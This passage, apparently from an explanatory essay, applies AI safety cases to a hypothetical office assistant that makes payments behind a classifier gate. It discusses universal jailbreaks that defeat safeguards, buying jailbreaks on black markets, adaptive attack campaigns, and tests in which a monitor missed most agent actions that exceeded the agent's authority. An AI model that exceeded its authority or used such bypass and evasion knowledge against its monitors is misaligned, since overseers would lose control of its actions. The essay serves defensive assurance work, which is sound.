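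After release, far more people will look for weaknesses. In the example safety case, testers therefore keep testing the assistant for as long as it is on sale. They also search the internet and black markets for jailbreaks, using the same resources as a novice. If the estimated risk is on course to exceed the limit, the developer has one month to improve the safeguards or restrict access.

Clymer and colleagues chose a one-month response time arbitrarily, then simulated whether it would be fast enough. In their simulation, a universal jailbreak suddenly defeats all the safeguards. The risk takes three months to cross the limit because novices need a long time to finish an attempt, so the developer has time to react. The three months depend on the chosen inputs and on the assumption that the jailbreak doesn't change how many people try. That assumption is optimistic, since news of an easy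 method could attract more people.

The method works poorly for harms that need only a few requests, and Clymer and colleagues leave these as an open problem. The office faces this kind of harm, because one message can produce a fraudulent payment within a minute. A month's delay could cost the full $15,000 that the daily cap allows, so the firm needs to react within a day.

### Arguing towards a conclusion someone wants

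In 2006 a Royal Air Force Nimrod aircraft caught fire over Afghanistan, and all 14 people on board died. A safety case had declared the aircraft safe. In a speech, *Zen and the Art of Safety Case Maintenance in the Post-Nimrod World* (Haddon-Cave, 2017), the judge who led the inquiry says that the safety case left 40% of the risks open or badly controlled, including the fatal one, and that nobody who flew or maintained the aircraft had helped to write it.

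*The Use of Safety Cases in Certification and Regulation* (Leveson, 2011) is the best-known critique of safety cases. In *NYTimes: The Next Accident Awaits*, a 2014 discussion on an engineering mailing list, Leveson blames confirmation bias, the tendency to look for evidence that supports what one already believes, and says it affects reviewers as much as writers. Ryan Greenblatt, an AI safety researcher quoted in *Should the AI safety community prioritize safety cases?*, fears that researchers will reason worse if their task is to argue that a model is safe. Even supporters of safety cases, such as Habli, Alexander and Hawkins, consider the objection credible.

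Wilkinson replies to Leveson in *Wilkinson Review of Leveson Paper*, drawing on his experience regulating North Sea oil platforms. He argues that Britain and Australia know about the bias and rely on a competent regulator to challenge each safety case rigorously. He agrees with Leveson that few rigorous studies show whether safety cases work, partly because major accidents are too rare to compare.

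Frontier AI has no regulator of that kind yet, so developers would have to arrange the challenge themselves. Barrett, Fox and colleagues (2025), in *Assessing confidence in frontier AI safety cases*, propose appointing people to find flaws, first inside the organisation and then outside it. They compare this with a trial, where the opposing biases of prosecution and defence partly cancel out. The comparison holds only if the challengers have access and resources similar to the developer's, and outside testers of AI systems seldom have them.

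Haddon-Cave's remedy is easier for a small firm to apply. He wanted short "risk cases" that set out why a system might be unsafe and how its risks are controlled. The office could ask a clerk who handles invoices to write half a page on how to steal $500 from the office, and require the supplier to answer every point.

### Numbers that look more exact than they are

Most of the inputs to an added risk figure of $1 million a year are guesses, even though the figure looks like a measurement. In *An Investigation of Proposed Techniques for Quantifying Confidence in Assurance Arguments*, Graydon and Holloway (2016) examined methods for calculating how far to trust a safety case. They found cases where the methods gave implausible results, and concluded that nobody should base decisions about critical systems on these methods without further validation.

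Barrett and colleagues ran into a related difficulty with a small part of a safety case about cyberattacks. That part had seven components, all of which had to be true. To be 95% confident in the conclusion, they needed to be 99.3% confident in each component, since 0.993⁷ is about 0.95. A complete case has many more components, and experts can rarely justify that much confidence in a forecast.

Bloomfield and Rushby (2025), in *Quantifying Confidence in Assurance 2.0 Arguments*, no longer recommend such multiplication for general use. When two kinds of evidence support the same claim, having both should raise confidence, but multiplying lowers it. They bring in numbers only after checking the logic of the argument and answering objections to it. They also point out that words can mislead as badly as numbers. People interpreted "fair chance" in different ways before the Bay of Pigs invasion,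 while managers relied on numerical estimates before the Challenger disaster despite engineers' serious doubts about the seals.

Clymer and colleagues acknowledge that their model is a toy with highly uncertain inputs, but think it is generally more helpful than no model. It is most helpful for showing how wrong a guess can be before the decision changes. With an added risk of $1 million and a limit of $5 million, the developer could underestimate the number of attempts by a factor of five without exceeding the limit. If experts' guesses range from 5 to 60 attempts a year, the guesses differ twelvefold but all support release. If one expert has good reasons to expect 150, the developer should settle that question before paying for more red-teaming.

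### When one published bypass removes the effort

Once somebody publishes a universal jailbreak, others only need to copy it. *E*(*r*) then falls to almost zero, and the added risk in the example returns to $33 million, however many hours the testers worked.

This objection is decisive against approving a mechanism once and for all, but weaker against a developer who keeps searching and can respond in time. Anthropic repaired Claude Fable 5 in under three weeks, so a month can be enough for a narrow repair, but a jailbreak that defeats every safeguard may take longer to fix. The developer in the example also buys jailbreaks on black markets if the price falls to what a novice might pay. That helps only with jailbreaks that are for sale. One shared privately can make the estimate badly wrong for months without any sign.

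An estimate of attacker effort therefore needs an expiry date and a list of events that cancel it.

### One page for the office

The firm can put its decision on a single page. All the results here are invented.

| Claim | Threshold | Test | Result | Remaining doubt | Approval ends if |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bypass: the assistant's mistakes | Gate approves at most 5% of harmful payments | 1,000 unseen harmful payments | 32 approved, or 3.2% (95% interval 2.2% to 4.5%). Met | The assistant may start making new kinds of mistake | Gate approves 10 or more of the month's 100 planted payments |
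| Bypass: outsiders with 1,000 messages | At most 1 in 100 obtains a payment | 120 adaptive campaigns | None succeeded, which supports a limit of only 1 in 40. Not yet met | Better testers might succeed | A fraudster receives a payment, or someone reports a working bypass |
| Failure | At most 1 unapproved payment in 1,000 faults, alarm within a minute | 3,000 varied faults | No unapproved payments, slowest alarm 41 seconds. Met | Faults that are not on the list | The bank's records show a payment without an approval, or a canary payment gets through |
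| Delay | 99.9% of verdicts within 200 milliseconds, stop order within 2 seconds | Ten one-hour runs at peak load, five of them with a flooded mailbox | 0.06% late, slowest stop 1.4 seconds, after the supplier added a server. Met | Larger floods | More than 0.1% of a day's verdicts are late, or a stop drill takes over 2 seconds |

Below the table, the page lists the versions of the gate and the assistant, the $500 daily cap, an expiry date six months away and the finance director as risk owner. It also records the decision to let the assistant pay established accounts on its own but require a clerk to approve every payment to a new account.

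That restriction follows from the row on outsiders. The firm should not relax the threshold to 1 in 40 now, because if it can change the threshold after seeing the result, no result can fail. It could reasonably have chosen 1 in 40 before the test, since with five fraudsters a month the expected loss would still be only $125. Meanwhile, the clerk covers most of the gap, because an outsider who is not already a supplier can receive stolen money only through an account the firm has not paid before. The firm can reconsider after another 180 campaigns.

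The events in the last column need as much thought as the thresholds. If the gate still misses 5% of harmful payments, ten or more of the 100 planted ones will get through, causing a false alarm, in fewer than 3% of months. If the miss rate has risen to 15%, the check will detect the rise in about 94% of months. But a stolen payment should end the approval immediately, because the fraudster can send the same message again tomorrow.

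### Logging, blocking with review, acting alone

The firm can increase its reliance on a mechanism in stages. GitHub's *Safe Rollout* recommends that automated workflows start by only reporting, then show the changes they propose, then run in a realistic trial if necessary, and only then change the live system. *Rolling Out AI Gateway Guardrails*, a software vendor's guide, likewise recommends starting a guardrail in monitoring mode and letting it block only after validation.

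While the office gate only logs, it records a verdict on every action, but people still make the decisions. A month of logging measures the false alarm rate and the delay very precisely, because it covers nearly a million harmless actions. It measures the miss rate much less precisely. If the gate would have missed 17 of 100 harmful actions, the 95% interval for the miss rate runs from 10% to 26%, and that assumes somebody recognises all 100 as harmful. The month also reveals almost nothing about how fraudsters would adapt to the gate. They still have to deceive a clerk, so they gain nothing from a message that only gets past the gate and have no reason to perfect one.

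Next, the gate may block actions while a person reviews what it approves. That person should have few reviews to do, because people who approve one request after another soon miss the dangerous ones, as Anthropic's testers did. For example, a clerk who reviews only the twenty payments a day that go to new accounts has time to phone the suppliers.

Once the gate has met every threshold, the assistant can act alone within its cap. If one of the listed events occurs, the firm can return to human review instead of switching the assistant off. This option makes people more willing to act on an uncertain warning sign.

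Anthropic expanded auto mode by customer group, which limits how many people a failure affects, whereas the office's stages limit what a failure can do to one firm. According to Anthropic's *Auto mode for Claude Code*, the classifier reviewed each tool call from the beginning, but only as a research preview for customers on one plan. When Anthropic made auto mode the default on most plans in August 2026, Enterprise customers still had to switch it on themselves, so that their administrators had time to review the change.

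### What forces a retest

Each step in the example safety case depends on an assumption, and if a change makes that assumption false, the evidence no longer supports that step. Clymer and colleagues assume, for instance, that the test requests resemble real ones and that the tested safeguards are no stronger than those in use. After a change, the firm can decide which tests to repeat by checking which assumptions the change affects.

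| Change | Why the old result may no longer hold | What to repeat |
|---|---|---|
| New model in the assistant | It may make different mistakes or obey more planted instructions | Unseen harmful payments and adaptive campaigns |
| Retrained classifier | Its errors have moved, including on cases it used to get right | All bypass tests, the false alarm count and the delay test |
| New tool or permission | Actions may have a route around the gate, or do more damage | The search for unchecked routes, fault tests and the estimate of harm |
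| New published attack | Earlier testers may not have known the technique | That attack and variants of it, within a day |
| Changed traffic | Test cases no longer resemble the work | Miss and false alarm rates on recent cases, and delay at the new peak |

A change in traffic is the easiest of these to overlook because nobody installs anything. Two tests of Claude Code's auto mode show how large the effect can be. Anthropic measured a miss rate of 17% on real actions by its staff's agents. BestHub's *Can Claude Code’s Auto Mode Replace Human Review?* describes a separate experiment with 128 scenarios that varied, among other things, how much damage an action could do. The classifier missed 115 of the 142 actions that exceeded the agent's authority, or 81%. The experiments differ in other ways too, but a firm whose work resembles those scenarios shouldn't rely on the 17% figure.

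Some changes need only part of the full set of tests. If the supplier only adds a server, the firm can repeat the delay and fault tests and keep its earlier bypass test results, as long as the classifier and its inputs are the same. An automatic nightly comparison of version numbers would catch changes the supplier forgot to announce.

### How much evidence low-stakes uses can do without

The aircraft software standard DO-178C sets more objectives for software whose failure would be more dangerous. At level A, for the most dangerous failures, developers must meet 71 objectives, and someone independent must check 33 of them (Rushby, 2017). Level D has 26 objectives and 5 independent checks. Bloomfield and Rushby would similarly relax the amount and rigour of the evidence for less risky systems, but would always require the argument to be logically sound.

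Filing documents is a low-stakes use for the office if people can find and move a misfiled contract. The firm could skip adaptive campaigns for this use and accept a gate that fails open. It could run a few hundred ordinary cases to check whether the gate works well enough to be useful, and log a month of use to see how often the gate gets in the way. For a use with intermediate stakes, such as payments of up to $20 a day, the firm might set a limit of 1 in 10 outsiders succeeding. By the rule of three, that takes about 30 unsuccessful campaigns instead of 300.

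The firm still needs proof that the stakes are low, because all the other savings depend on it. If the assistant's filing permission also lets it delete the archive or share a folder with strangers, a mistake could do far more harm than misplacing a contract. Testers should therefore spend an afternoon trying every action the permission allows, including those the assistant has never used.
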